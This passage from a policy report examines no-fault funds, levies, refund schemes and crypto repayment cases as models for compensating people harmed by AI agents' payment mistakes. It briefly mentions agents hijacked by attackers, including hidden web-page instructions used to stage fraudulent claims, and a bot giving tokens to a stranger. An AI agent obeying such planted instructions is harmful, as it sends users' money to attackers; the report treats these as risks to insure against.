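Each scheme began with harms people already understood. Doctors can recognise a broken arm or a severe allergic reaction, and the vaccine table could list such injuries because researchers had studied them for years. COVID-19 vaccines were new and had no table, so the countermeasures programme had to examine every claim separately. By June 2026 it still had 6,756 claims waiting.

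The vaccine tax is also cheap to collect and hard to avoid, because a handful of manufacturers make nearly all the vaccines sold in the United States and already count their doses. Workers' compensation and motor insurance have millions of payers, but the state already has records it can check, since employers report their payrolls for tax and drivers must register their cars. Even so, more people avoid paying under this approach. About one American driver in seven has no insurance, according to the Insurance Research Council, an industry group.

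The amounts were predictable too. The vaccine fund receives a few claims per million doses, and most are unrelated, so a small tax builds up a reserve before a bad year. The thousands of autism claims were the closest thing to a sudden shared loss, and the fund survived them because the special masters rejected them.

Finally, all of these schemes pay for injuries to the body. Ruser's results suggest that some workers exaggerate a bad back, but very few people would hurt themselves badly to collect two-thirds of their wages. Medical records also provide evidence from someone who gains nothing from the claim. Both safeguards are weaker for lost money, because two people can stage a bad payment between them without either being worse off.

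## Could a no-fault fund cover losses caused by AI agents?

A no-fault fund could probably cover payments that an agent plainly got wrong, such as a transfer to the wrong account or a purchase above the user's limit. It would work less well for trading losses and false statements, because someone would still have to investigate what happened. Nobody has set up such a fund for AI agents, and the published proposals leave out most of the details, including the size of the levy. The best evidence on how one might work for financial losses comes from the UK, where banks have had to refund most victims of payment scams since October 2024.

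### The proposals

Haykel's report for Americans for Responsible Innovation comes closest to proposing a fund for financial losses. It suggests a pilot for AI agents in finance that would cover unauthorised transactions above a minimum amount. Victims would only have to show that the loss happened and fell into a covered category. A schedule would set the compensation for each category, and business disruption could be one of the categories. Haykel seems to expect developers to pay for the fund, but gives no rate, minimum or cap.

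The minimum would keep out claims that cost more to handle than they are worth, but if set too high it would also exclude losses too small to sue over, where the case for a fund is strongest. A $1,000 minimum would exclude the user in Case 1, whose agent bought an unwanted $900 item.

*Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (Tran, 2025) proposes a state-backed fund modelled on vaccine injury programmes. It would cover harm from AI products in regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new products under a regulator's supervision with temporary exemptions from some laws. Companies in a sandbox remain liable for the harm they cause, but Tran argues that victims often receive too little compensation and receive it too late. State backing makes some sense here because a regulator approved the test, but the fund would not cover people who use agents already on sale.

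*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) considers people harmed by AI from another country but deliberately does not design a fund. Its most useful comparison is with nuclear treaties, which place all liability on the plant's operator, so victims know whom to claim from. Under the Paris Convention, private insurance covers at least €700 million, a national layer adds at least €500 million, and the member countries together add at least €300 million. Tran doubts that AI has an equivalent of the operator, since many companies that deploy it are small. For payments, the developer of the agent product is the natural candidate for that role. Some of those developers are startups, which is a reason to back them with a fund.

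Proposals for no-fault AI funds began to include financial losses only fairly recently. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) suggested funds as a way around uncertain liability law, but the fund it outlined would have covered only injuries and deaths.

### What would trigger a payment?

A no-fault fund's coverage would depend heavily on how it defined an "unauthorised" payment. US banking law probably treats an agent's payment as authorised if the user gave the agent access to the account, so a fund that used this definition would cover very little. The fund would need its own definition, based on whether the payment matched the user's instructions.

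A fund could adapt the vaccine programme's table of presumed injuries by listing a few errors that it always covers: paying the wrong person, paying more than the invoice or the user's limit, paying the same bill twice, and paying after the user has withdrawn permission. Staff could check each of these against the user's instructions and the bank's records, without examining how the model works.

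A list like this would exclude trades that followed instructions but lost money, and purchases that met the instructions but disappointed the user. The user in Case 1 would therefore qualify only if the instructions had ruled out the item. The false confirmation in Case 2 would need a separate category, and the supplier would have to prove that it shipped the goods because of the message.

The fund would also have to work out the size of the loss. A user who keeps an unwanted item hasn't lost its full price, so the fund should require a return or deduct what the item would sell for. Lost data has no purchase price, so the fund could pay a fixed amount for each day of disruption. This would overpay some victims and underpay others, but it would save the cost of arguing over each victim's accounts.

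### Who would pay the levy, and on what?

The value of the payments an agent makes is probably the best base for a levy. A charge per subscriber would be easier to collect, but someone whose agent spends $50 a month would pay as much as someone whose agent spends $50,000.

British bank transfers give a rough idea of how large a levy might need to be. In the first year of the refund rules, scams took about £116 of every £1 million that people sent through the main system for instant transfers. If agents' mistakes cost the same proportion, a levy of about 0.01% would cover them, or 10 cents on a $900 purchase. Nobody has measured the proportion for agents, and it could be many times higher.

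Card networks could collect the levy on payments that agents make with their own tokens. They can't recognise an agent that uses a saved card or logs in with the user's password, so for those payments the fund would have to rely on developers' reports and audit them. People can also run their own agents on models that anyone can download. No company would collect the levy from them, so the fund would have to exclude them or cover them for free.

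### Flat and risk-rated levies

The safeguard from the earlier sections costs a developer $30 a year per user and cuts the user's expected loss from $80 to $20. If ten developers of equal size, none with the safeguard, pay into a fund that covers every loss, the fund needs $80 a year per user before administrative costs.

Under a flat levy, every developer pays the same rate. If one installs the safeguard, the fund saves $60 for each of that developer's users but spreads the saving across all ten companies, so the levy falls only to $74. The developer has spent $30 to save $6, whereas under a risk-rated levy it would save the full $60.

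| Levy | Developer's yearly cost per user with the safeguard | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | $104 ($30 + $74) | $80 |
| Risk-rated | $50 ($30 + $20) | $80 |

Under a flat levy, every developer therefore saves money by skipping the safeguard, and society loses $30 a year per user. The incentive to skip it grows as more companies join the fund. Even with only two developers of equal size, a developer's saving from adopting the safeguard would only equal its cost.

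The rating doesn't have to be exact, because any discount above $30, half of the true difference in risk, would be enough. The fund could rate large developers on their past claims. A developer with 20,000 users would expect about 400 losses a year without the safeguard and 100 with it, so the two cases would be easy to tell apart. A developer with 100 users has a 13% chance of a year without losses if it skips the safeguard and a 61% chance if it installs it. One year without losses is weak evidence that such a small developer installed the safeguard, so the fund would have to check.

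Past claims are even less useful for rare failures that hit every user at once. A developer with a 2% chance each year of releasing a disastrous update has an 82% chance of releasing none in ten years. Its levy should therefore depend on how it tests and releases updates.

### Britain's refunds for scam victims

In an authorised push payment scam, the victim sends the money, believing that the recipient is a genuine seller, an investment firm or their own bank. UK law already protected people whose money a thief took without permission, but refunds for people tricked into paying depended mostly on a voluntary code until October 7, 2024, when the Payment Systems Regulator made them compulsory.

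Suppose a woman transfers £600 for a sofa that doesn't exist. She reports it to her bank, which normally has five business days to refund her and may hold back up to £100. Her bank then recovers half of the refund from the bank that received the money. The scheme caps claims at £85,000, which the regulator cut from a planned £415,000 shortly before the scheme began.

The scheme doesn't cover civil disputes with a seller, such as when a sofa arrives in the wrong colour. It also excludes card payments, payments abroad, payments to crypto exchanges and most transfers between a person's own accounts. Banks may refuse claims from customers who were very careless, for example by ignoring clear warnings, unless the customer was vulnerable in a way that affected their ability to protect themselves. The scheme protects individuals, very small businesses and small charities.

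Each bank in the scheme pays for the scams that pass through its own accounts, rather than paying a levy into a central fund. Banks that let through more fraud therefore pay more, as they would under a fully risk-rated levy.

Banks had repaid victims £316 million by the end of March 2026, or 88% of the money lost in qualifying claims, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). They closed 82% of claims within five business days and 98% within 35. They rejected 3% of claims because the customer had not been careful enough.

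But almost a third of the 438,300 claims didn't qualify. The share of all losses repaid, including those outside the rules, rose from 54% to 65%, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned. Repayment rates at individual firms ranged from 21% to 94%, partly because firms recorded claims differently.

The claims are comparable in size to losses from agents' mistakes. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that about 69% of cases in the first half of 2026 were purchase scams, with losses of £66 million, or roughly £690 each. That is about the same as the $900 loss in Case 1. The scheme is cheap to run compared with the vaccine programme, where lawyers' fees come to $44,000 per award. Frontier Economics estimates that the rules cost payment firms an extra £44 million to £56 million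 a year, or around 20p for each pound they now refund, including some spending on scam prevention.

### Did the refunds reduce fraud?

Frontier Economics estimated that the value of these scams fell by 21%, or £73 million a year, between 2023 and the first year of the rules. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by between 52% and 94%. The five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most, and some didn't cut it at all. One firm said the expected cost of refunds had led its chief executive to review its fraud controls. It then began holding back risky payments and using new software to detect them, and its losses were about half what it had forecast.

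This is what a risk-rated levy should do, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the figures. The rules applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. Firms with unusually high fraud in one period also tend to improve in the next, whatever the rules.

The banks' trade association, UK Finance (2026), responded that this kind of fraud had risen by 19% in 2025. It counts scams when a bank closes the claim and, unlike Frontier Economics, includes payments abroad and by larger businesses. Frontier Economics counted scams when they happened and left out those reported more than six months later, which include many investment and romance scams. Both trends could therefore be real.

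However, losses rose by 22% and cases by 25% in the first half of 2026, according to Business Quarter's report of UK Finance data. Most of those cases were purchase scams, which victims tend to notice quickly, so late reporting probably can't explain all of the increase.

Some fraud also moved to payments abroad, which the refund rules don't cover. Losses on these payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier Economics put the scheme's net benefit at £17 million to £29 million a year. If the rules caused that whole rise, and scams not yet reported fell as much as those already reported, the result would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. The evidence is stronger that victims got more of their money back without any clear increase in fraud.

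The UK rules make only payment firms pay for refunds, although 58% of cases in early 2026 started on online platforms, which are among the companies best placed to prevent scams. Copying these rules for AI agents would repeat the mistake by making banks pay for errors that developers could prevent. The developer and the bank that received the money could instead split each loss equally, since that bank can spot a suspicious account. But a developer that bears half of each loss saves exactly $30 by installing the $30 safeguard, so its share would have to be slightly higher for the safeguard to save it money overall.

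The current refund rules don't help a user whose agent bought the wrong thing. It is unclear whether they protect a user when a scam deceived the agent rather than the user. The UK government's *Payments Forward Plan* includes a review of whether payments by AI agents need new regulation. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a consultation on the refund rules for December 2026 and a decision for May 2027. The consultation will cover how to treat careless customers and civil disputes.

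### Caps, deductibles and invented claims

The £85,000 cap seems to do little harm, since reimbursement up to that limit covers more than 99% of refundable claims in full and more than 95% of their value. A fund for agents could probably set a similar cap for consumers, though it would cover less than half of the supplier's loss in Case 2.

A small deductible like the UK's £100 saves money on minor claims but does little to make users careful. In the earlier example, setting a spending limit costs the user $5 of effort. If the limit cuts the yearly chance of a $4,000 loss from 0.5% to 0.25%, a $100 deductible makes it worth 25 cents to the user. The deductible would have to reach $2,000, half of the loss, to make the limit worth setting. Making a limit a condition of cover would be fairer, because the fund can check whether the user set one.

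Invented claims are a bigger worry. A user could have an agent "mistakenly" pay a friend, claim the loss from the fund and split the money with the friend. They could also hide instructions on a web page to hijack their own agent, and use software to repeat the fraud thousands of times.

The UK's experience is fairly reassuring. Banks rejected only 0.5% of claims by value as invented, though some suspected that more were invented but couldn't prove it. The bank receiving the money pays half of the refund, which gives it a reason to look closely at the recipient's account. A fund for losses caused by agents could also require instructions that the user signed before the payment, limit the number of claims each user can make, and pursue the recipient for the money.

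### Paying first and recovering the money later

The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund combines quick payment with liability. The Coast Guard runs the fund, which is financed mainly by a tax of a few cents per barrel of oil. If a spill closes a fishing ground, a fisher who loses income first asks the ship's owner to pay. If the owner refuses or hasn't settled within 90 days, the fisher can claim from the fund, which then pursues the owner for the money. Haykel points out that this preserves the owner's reason to be careful.

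The fund can do this because the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 makes the owner strictly liable, up to a limit. The Act also lets people recover lost profits even if the oil never touched their property, which is often not possible under ordinary negligence law.

The same design would solve one of the main problems with suing over agents' mistakes. Few people would hire a lawyer over a $900 loss, but a fund that had paid 1,000 such claims could bring one case for $900,000. It would also have a better chance of recovering its money than British banks, which got back only 16% of the value of refundable claims. The banks were pursuing scammers, who are harder to identify and find than developers.

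However, whoever takes over a user's claim normally gets only the rights the user had. If the user's contract caps the developer's liability at $240, the fund could recover no more than that. To let the fund recover more, lawmakers would have to make developers directly liable to it, regardless of their contracts with users. Developers that could pay would then pay for their own mistakes, and the levy would cover only administration and losses caused by developers that had gone bankrupt or couldn't be found. The levy would be much smaller, so charging it at a flat rate would do less damage.

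### Objections

Haykel recognises that developers may invest less in safety if a fund pays for the harm. The example above shows that this is a serious problem with a flat levy, but risk-rating and recourse both greatly reduce it. Users might also become careless. Frontier Economics found no sign of this among British bank customers, but only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew that the refund rules existed, so a well-known fund might affect users more.

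A voluntary fund would also struggle to keep its safest members. Suppose half of the users belong to a developer with the safeguard and half to one without it, and both developers pay a flat levy of $50 per user. The careful developer could leave and cover its own users' losses for $20 each, and the other developer's levy would then rise to $80. Compulsory membership would prevent this, as would charging the careful developer $20 per user. Haykel also suggests offering immunity from lawsuits to developers that join the fund and accept outside audits. Immunity would attract members, but it would be a mistake if it also stopped the fund from recovering what it has paid out from them.

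Nobody has the data to set the levy accurately. Haykel proposes starting with narrow pilots and having the federal government collect incident reports. The UK avoided the problem because banks there pay each claim as it arrives. A fund could similarly bill developers every three months for the claims it had just paid. Startups may have no money when the bill comes, so they might have to post a deposit.

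Tran's main concern in the later paper is public money. Many scholars support no-fault compensation for AI, but far fewer want the state to pay for it, because companies would keep the profits while taxpayers covered the losses. A shopping agent mainly benefits its user and developer, whereas vaccination also protects people who weren't vaccinated. Tran sees a stronger case for state backing where the government is closely involved, as with sandboxes, public-private partnerships and systems the state deploys.

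An industry levy answers most of this objection, but a single faulty update could still cost more than the fund holds. The government could lend the fund the difference and recover it through later levies. US deposit insurance works roughly this way. Banks' premiums pay for it, and it can borrow from the Treasury in a crisis and charge the banks more afterwards. But Congress might forgive the loan, and developers who expected that would have less reason to prevent the failure.

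## How have victims of DeFi and other crypto losses been repaid?

Some victims of very large crypto thefts have got all their money back within weeks, usually because someone chose to repay them without a court order. These cases are relevant to AI agents because they show who pays when the law doesn't require anyone to. They also involve payments that, like agents' crypto payments, no bank can reverse.

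| Case | Loss | Who paid | Share victims got back | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitfinex, 2016 | $72 million | The exchange, out of later profits and shares | 100% in dollars, if they waited | 8 months |
| MakerDAO, 2020 | Up to $8.3 million | A Maker company, in a settlement | About 14% | 39 months |
| Wormhole, 2022 | $320 million | A wealthy backer | 100% | 19 hours |
| Euler, 2023 | $197 million | The attacker | 100% | 3 weeks |
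| Cetus, 2025 | $223 million | Mostly frozen loot | 85% to 99%, and the rest in tokens | 17 days |
| Binance, 2026 | $6.3 billion | The exchange | 100% | 2 weeks |

### Why there is often nobody to sue

DeFi users usually have no equivalent of a bank that owes them their money and can be sued if it loses it. They send tokens to a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds and moves funds by fixed rules. If an attacker exploits a flaw in those rules, the program sends them funds just as it would a depositor. The attacker is usually anonymous, and the developers can argue that they published software and never held anyone's money.

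People who hold a project's governance tokens often run it by voting, an arrangement known as a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO). A DAO may have no directors and no legal existence, but courts have started to allow lawsuits despite this. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed an investor to sue Lido DAO as a general partnership, whose partners are personally liable for its debts. In September 2025 the court found that the defence had waited too long to demand private arbitration, according to the law firm Duane Morris (2025). Treating a DAO as a partnership helps investors who have large claims and a rich partner to pursue, but someone who lost $900 would still have to find the token holders first.

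### A vote against the victims

Victims of MakerDAO's 2020 failure tried to get money from both its token holders and its foundation. MakerDAO's users lock up ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, in a "vault" and borrow Dai, a token meant to stay worth one dollar. If a vault holds ether worth $150 against a loan of 100 Dai and ether's price falls any further, MakerDAO auctions the ether. A normal auction repays the loan plus a 13% penalty and returns the other $37 to the vault's owner.

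On March 12, 2020, crypto prices collapsed as the pandemic spread. MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) describes how around 1,200 vaults went to auction while Ethereum was badly congested. Only about four firms were bidding, and congestion or a shortage of Dai kept some of them out for hours. Two of the others won many of the auctions with bids of almost nothing, so the owners of those vaults got nothing back.

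The owner in the example would have lost $37 rather than $150, because they kept the 100 Dai. This probably explains why estimates of the total loss differ so much. The crypto news site CoinDesk put it at $8.33 million, which seems to be the full value of the ether that sold for nothing. The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020) quotes a community member's estimate that owners received up to $2.5 million less than they would have if the auctions had worked.

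The unpaid loans also left Maker about 5.4 million Dai short. Under its rules, Maker had to cover such a shortfall by creating and selling new MKR, its governance token, and by March 29 it had sold 20,980 MKR for 5.3 million Dai. This diluted the existing MKR holders, who in effect paid to protect everyone holding Dai. No rule provided for compensating the vault owners, so the MKR holders had to decide whether to pay them.

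In an early MakerDAO poll, 65% of votes favoured compensation, according to CryptoSlate's *DeFi posterchild MakerDAO reflects on $4 Million “Black Thursday” ETH losses*. In the final vote in September 2020, 65% opposed any payment, though only 38 holders took part, with about 9% of all MKR. The most generous option in MakerDAO's *Vault Compensation Plan Approval Poll* (2020) was 24.67% of a vault's collateral. The owner of a vault with $150 of collateral would have received $37, the same amount a normal auction would have returned.

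Maker would have paid the compensation in new MKR, and CoinDesk points out that this gave the voters a reason to refuse. They could also reasonably argue that vault owners had accepted the risk of an auction and that the auctions had followed the published rules. But nobody neutral weighed those arguments, because the voters were the ones who would have paid. An industry pool has the same weakness if its members decide which losses qualify.

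Peter Johnson, a vault owner, sued in April 2020 on behalf of all the affected owners, seeking up to $28.35 million. The judge first enforced terms of service that required him to arbitrate individually, according to *Maker Wins Motion To Compel Individual Arbitration* (2020), a note by Skadden, Maker's lawyers. The case later returned to court, and she dismissed every claim in February 2023, according to Skadden's *Maker Defendants Win Dismissal of ‘Black Thursday’ Class Action* (2023).

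The judge let Johnson amend his complaint, and he settled with one Maker company that June for $1.16 million, according to Blockworks' *Maker firm settles for $1.16M with users liquidated in Covid crash*. Before lawyers' fees, that was 14% of the higher loss estimate of $8.3 million, or 46% of the lower one.

### Backers who refill the gap

Wormhole is a bridge between blockchains. Someone who deposits ether with it on Ethereum receives a token on another blockchain, Solana, that entitles the holder to the ether. On February 2, 2022, an attacker exploited Wormhole for 120,000 ether. Without replacement funds, many of those tokens would have been unbacked. According to Wormhole's timeline, the theft happened at 18:26 UTC and the contract holding the ether was full again at 13:08 the next day.

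The money came from Jump Crypto, an arm of the Chicago trading firm Jump Trading, which had helped to develop Wormhole. No court had ordered Jump to pay. *$320 million crypto hack is no big deal for the trading firm* (Baker, Yang and Kharif, 2022) treats the refund as a sign of how large the firm had become in crypto. With that much at stake, Jump might well have lost more than it paid if it had let the tokens collapse.

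Jump also seems to have got its ether back a year later. The thief had moved it into Oasis, a DeFi service whose operators could change its program, and Jump and Oasis took the ether out together, according to Blockworks' *Jump Crypto Just Counter-Exploited the Wormhole Hacker for $140 Million* (2023). Oasis said it was acting on an order from the High Court in London. Jump had paid the victims first and then sought to recover the money from the thief, much as the US oil spill fund does with shipowners.

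Many backers funded the largest DeFi rescue of 2026. On April 18, attackers took $292 million from Kelp DAO, whose rsETH token represents ether deposited by its users. Aave, a large lending protocol, accepted rsETH as collateral, so the theft threatened to leave its lenders with bad debts. Within 12 days, a relief fund named DeFi United had secured over $300 million. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that about 55,000 ether of this came from Aave's DAO and Mantle.

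This arrangement resembles the nuclear operators' shared layer of cover, except that contributions were voluntary. Aave's DAO had a reason to contribute because it had its own lenders to protect. Users of a small protocol with the same flaw and no connection to a rich one would probably get nothing, however careful they had been. Users who expect a rescue also have less reason to check how safe a protocol is before depositing.

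### An exchange that could pay and one that couldn't

Binance is a centralised exchange, a company that holds customers' crypto for them, so its customers had someone to sue, but they didn't need to. Binance froze withdrawals after thieves stole crypto from it on October 29, 2026. The Straits Times' *Binance details US$3.6 billion in net outflows after cyber theft* (2026) reports that within days the company had replaced about 95% of the stolen crypto from its corporate, emergency and insurance funds.

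Binance resumed withdrawals of bitcoin, ether and some dollar-linked tokens on November 1, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Binance resumes bitcoin, ether withdrawals after covering bulk of stolen $6.3 billion* (2026). Customers then withdrew $3.6 billion more than they deposited. On November 3 Richard Teng, Binance's co-chief executive, said the company would absorb the whole loss and had replaced 98% of it, as Altus (2026) reports in *Binance co-CEO says customers won't lose a dime after massive $6B heist*. By November 12 Binance had fully compensated its users, using more than $6.3 billion of its own reserves, according to Kommersant's *Binance возместила своим клиентам похищенные хакерами $6,3 млрд* (2026).

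Customers therefore got all their crypto back, though some waited four weeks to use it. Binance lifted the rest of the freeze around November 27 and said it could account for every customer's assets (Cabral, 2026, *Binance lifts crypto withdrawal freeze as '$6.3bn theft recovery complete'*). Anyone who needed to sell during the freeze may have lost money that the repayment didn't cover.

This is also the largest known loss in which a hijacked AI tool played a part. The tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element in an otherwise familiar attack, according to the security executive Ori Segal, quoted in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). Binance bore the whole loss, which few companies deploying such tools could do. Even its emergency fund, SAFU, would not have been enough. The fund held about $500 million in early December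 and was half full, according to *Binance Repays Users After $6.3B Hack, but SAFU Is Half Full* (Brooks, 2026). A full fund would cover less than a sixth of another theft that size.

Bitfinex, another exchange, couldn't cover the loss when thieves took bitcoin worth nearly $72 million on August 2, 2016, so it spread the loss over every account. It announced that each customer had lost 36.067% of their balance and would receive one "BFX" token for every dollar lost. The cut applied even to customers who held only cash (Fortune, 2016). Bitfinex argued that a liquidation would have had much the same result.

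A Bitfinex customer with $10,000 in cash kept $6,393 and received about 3,607 BFX tokens. They could hold the tokens until Bitfinex redeemed them, ask to exchange them for shares in its parent company, or sell them. For most of 2016 the tokens traded at between $0.49 and $0.65, according to CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Exchange Bitfinex Buys Back All Remaining 'Hack Credit' Tokens* (2017). A customer who needed money and sold at $0.50 permanently lost about $1,800. Those who held their tokens got the full $1 for each on April 3, 2017, when Bitfinex redeemed the last of them. Bitfinex's *100% Redemption of Outstanding BFX Tokens* (2017) attributes the repayment to record operating results in March and a surge in exchanges for shares.

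The scheme kept Bitfinex in business so that it could earn the money it owed, which a bankruptcy might have prevented. It was less generous to customers whose bitcoin had been stolen. Bitfinex's *Security Breach & BFX Token FAQ* explains that the exchange fixed each loss in dollars at the August 3 price, and bitcoin's price nearly doubled over the next eight months.

Drift, a DeFi trading platform, is trying a similar approach. In early April 2026 attackers took $285 million after spending weeks deceiving the people whose signatures controlled its funds, according to the security company Runtime Verification (2026). Tether, which issues the largest dollar-linked token, has committed $127.5 million as part of a package to finance a recovery pool, Travers Smith reports. Users will receive tradable tokens that represent a claim on the pool. The pool also depends on future revenue, so users who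 sell early will probably take a discount, as Bitfinex's customers did.

### Thieves who give the money back

On March 13, 2023, an attacker drained about $197 million from Euler, a DeFi lending protocol, by exploiting one missing check in a function that developers had added to fix a much smaller bug. An auditor had reviewed the function and had a strong reason to be careful, since it also insured Euler for up to $10 million.

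Euler Labs, the company that develops the protocol, has published its own account of the next three weeks. On the second day it sent the attacker a public message on the blockchain, saying it would offer $1 million for information leading to an arrest unless 90% of the money came back within 24 hours. The attacker ignored the deadline, sent some ether through a service that hides where funds come from, and sent more to an address belonging to North Korean hackers.

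The attacker also refunded a single user, who had written that their life savings were gone. This person received 100 ether, about 12 more than they had lost, and returned the extra. Many others sent similar pleas and got nothing.

Meanwhile, investigators gathered clues to the attacker's identity, and Euler Labs kept pressing the attacker by email. On March 25 the attacker returned 51,000 ether, worth about $90 million, and by April 3 had returned the rest. The price of ether had risen, so the returned assets were worth about $240 million, more than the users as a group had lost.

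Euler Labs' founder writes that there is very little hope of this working when the thief is a state or organised crime. Euler's attacker seemed inexperienced, partly because a trading bot had copied the first theft and got in ahead of it. Neither threats nor sympathy is likely to persuade the North Korean group that the FBI blames for the Binance theft.

A worse problem is that these offers can reward theft more than honest reporting. Euler would have paid up to $1 million for a report of a critical flaw, but it offered to let the thief keep 10% of the stolen money, or nearly $20 million. Euler later withdrew that offer and the attacker returned everything, but the next person to find a flaw may still conclude that stealing pays better. Euler also promised to drop its investigations if the money came back, which makes theft less risky.

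In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg extracted more than $100 million from Mango Markets, a DeFi platform. He offered Mango's DAO $46 million if it let him keep $70 million as a bounty and promised not to seek criminal charges. He then cast more than 33 million votes for his own proposal using tokens from the exploit, according to the law firm McMillan, but it fell short of the roughly 100 million votes needed. A second proposal passed, and Eisenberg returned about $67 million and kept about $47 million.

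Mango's users were better off accepting the deal than getting nothing. But such deals hurt users of other protocols, who have no vote on them, because each large bounty makes the next theft more attractive. Capping the bounty for returned money at the reward for honestly reporting the flaw would remove the extra profit from stealing. A protocol would find it hard to keep to that cap while a thief held its users' savings.

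### Freezing the loot

On May 22, 2025, an attacker drained about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, and moved roughly $61 million of it to Ethereum. Sui's validators, the operators whose computers confirm transactions, then stopped processing any from the attacker's addresses. This froze the remaining $162 million, according to CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack*.

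Only the attacker could sign a transfer of the frozen money, so the validators voted on a change to Sui's software that would let a specified address act for the attacker in exactly two transactions. Each validator's vote counted in proportion to its stake, the tokens that holders had entrusted to it. The Sui Foundation, which supports the network, excluded its own stake to stay neutral. Voting opened on May 27, and validators with 90.9% of the stake voted yes. The money went into a wallet with six keys, any four of which could release it. Cetus, the foundation and a security auditor held two each.

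Cetus added $7 million of its own and a $30 million loan from the foundation, and reopened on June 8, as The Defiant's *Cetus Protocol Relaunches, Restores Over 50% TVL After $220 Million Exploit* (2025) reports. Together with the frozen money, these funds came to $199 million, or 89% of the loss. Individual pools got back between 85% and 99%, according to the news site Unchained. Cetus promised the rest in its own token, so the amount victims finally receive depends on the token's price. It set aside 15% of the token supply for this, most of it to be released over 12 months.

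This vote went so differently from MakerDAO's because the validators were giving away a thief's money, whereas MKR holders would have been giving away their own. The method also requires cooperative validators to act quickly, and many people in crypto regard the power to seize a thief's tokens as a power to seize anyone's. It is far too cumbersome for ordinary losses, since nobody will change a blockchain's software to reverse a $900 mistake.

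### Cover from a mutual

Nexus Mutual lets crypto users buy cover in advance against losses on a particular protocol or exchange, and it pays claims from members' fees and its own capital. Unlike an ordinary insurer, it has discretion over whether to pay. A committee of chosen experts, which replaced open voting by members, checks each claim against the cover's wording and votes within 72 hours. This change reduces the problem MakerDAO had, where the people who would pay the compensation also decided whether to grant it.

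Nexus Mutual paid quickly after the Euler theft. *Claims paid*, its public list of every claim, shows nine approved Euler claims dated three to ten days after the theft, when the attacker still held nearly all the money. They total about $2.4 million, just over 1% of what the attacker took.

The same list shows about $5.2 million paid to customers of FTX, an exchange that collapsed in November 2022. Most of those claims date from February 2023, after a waiting period and two years before FTX's bankruptcy estate began repaying customers. Payment also depends on the cover's wording. All 18 claims over MakerDAO failed, probably because the cover sold at the time was for faulty programs, and Maker's auctions had run as written.

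Little of the money at risk is covered. Nexus Mutual reports that it paid its members a little over $95,000 after the collapse of a project called Stream Finance caused a $93 million loss in late 2025. According to its review of 2025, the mutual collected more than $5.7 million in fees that year and paid about $370,000 in claims. That is about six cents in claims for each dollar of fees, but one quiet year is weak evidence of the value of a fund for rare disasters. In October 2026 the mutual approved two claims for $6.1 million after a dollar-linked token called Neutrl USD lost its value. The two claims exceeded all the fees from 2025 and raised the total it had ever paid by about a third, to nearly $25 million.

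Cover for exchanges has stricter conditions. Nexus Mutual's *Custody Cover* pays only if the exchange goes bankrupt, halts withdrawals for at least 100 days, or passes a loss of 10% or more on to all its users. Protecting $10,000 at Binance cost between $338 and $425 a year in November 2026. Bitfinex's 36% cut would have qualified, but a covered Binance customer who couldn't reach their money for four weeks during the freeze would have received nothing.

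Aave lenders who had bought cover before the theft from Kelp could claim if Kelp's failure left them with bad debts, according to Nexus Mutual's *KelpDAO & LayerZero* (2026), which reported no claims so far. If the relief fund covers those debts, the members who paid for protection will end up no better off than the lenders who didn't. Free rescues make cover harder to sell, just as people are slow to insure against floods when they expect the government to help.

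### How much comes back, and what that means for agents

The best-known cases turned out unusually well for victims. The security company PeckShield counted about $2.6 billion lost to crypto hacks and scams in 2023 and about $675 million recovered, or roughly a quarter. For 2024, it counted about $3 billion lost and $490 million recovered, or 16%. But recovering stolen funds is different from repaying victims. Binance's customers have their money, yet the recovery rate for 2026 will be very low unless someone gets the $6.3 billion back from North Korea.

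Most of these remedies would do little for the losses that AI agents cause through ordinary mistakes. Large thefts attract rescue funds and votes partly because they threaten a whole network. In March 2025 an attacker got into the control panel of AIXBT, an AI agent that comments on crypto markets, and made it send about 55 ether, worth roughly $106,000. A loss that size would hurt an individual but is far too small to threaten anyone else. Mutual cover wouldn't help with bad trades either, since Nexus Mutual excludes economic losses and pays only for events such as a failure of the protocol itself.

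A mistaken payment is harder still to recover, because there is no thief. The trading bot Lobstar Wilde sent its tokens to a stranger who had asked for a gift, so validators would have had no stolen money to freeze, and a threat of arrest would have been empty. Many legal systems let people reclaim money they paid by mistake, but the bot's owner would first have had to identify the recipient, and then hope they hadn't already sold the tokens.

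## Can money locked up in advance pay victims automatically?

A deposit can pay victims automatically when a program can check that an agent broke a rule, for example by paying more than an agreed limit. A program can't check whether the agent bought what its user wanted, so someone has to judge those claims. Locking up enough money to cover everything an agent might lose is also expensive.

### What a deposit changes

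A developer or deployer that posts collateral sets aside money it can't freely withdraw, and forfeits some of it if its agent causes a loss. This helps with the judgment-proof problem because the money is set aside before the loss happens. If the firm in Case 2 had locked up $180,000 before its agent falsely confirmed a payment, the supplier could have claimed the deposit instead of waiting in line with the other creditors. That assumes bankruptcy law would treat the deposit as separate from the firm's own assets.

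A deposit also gives a developer with little money a reason to be careful. The $30 safeguard from the earlier sections is worth buying only if the developer expects to pay more than half of its users' losses. A deposit of just over half the possible loss is therefore enough to make the developer buy the safeguard, though it covers only about half of the victim's loss.

Collateral matters most when there is nobody to sue. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that a firm run entirely by agents has to post collateral or buy insurance before others can trust it. Collateral compensates victims only if they receive the forfeited money. Many blockchains destroy the stake of any validator that cheats, which deters cheating but repays nobody. *STAKESURE* (2024) proposes giving the money to victims instead.

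### How much has to be locked up?

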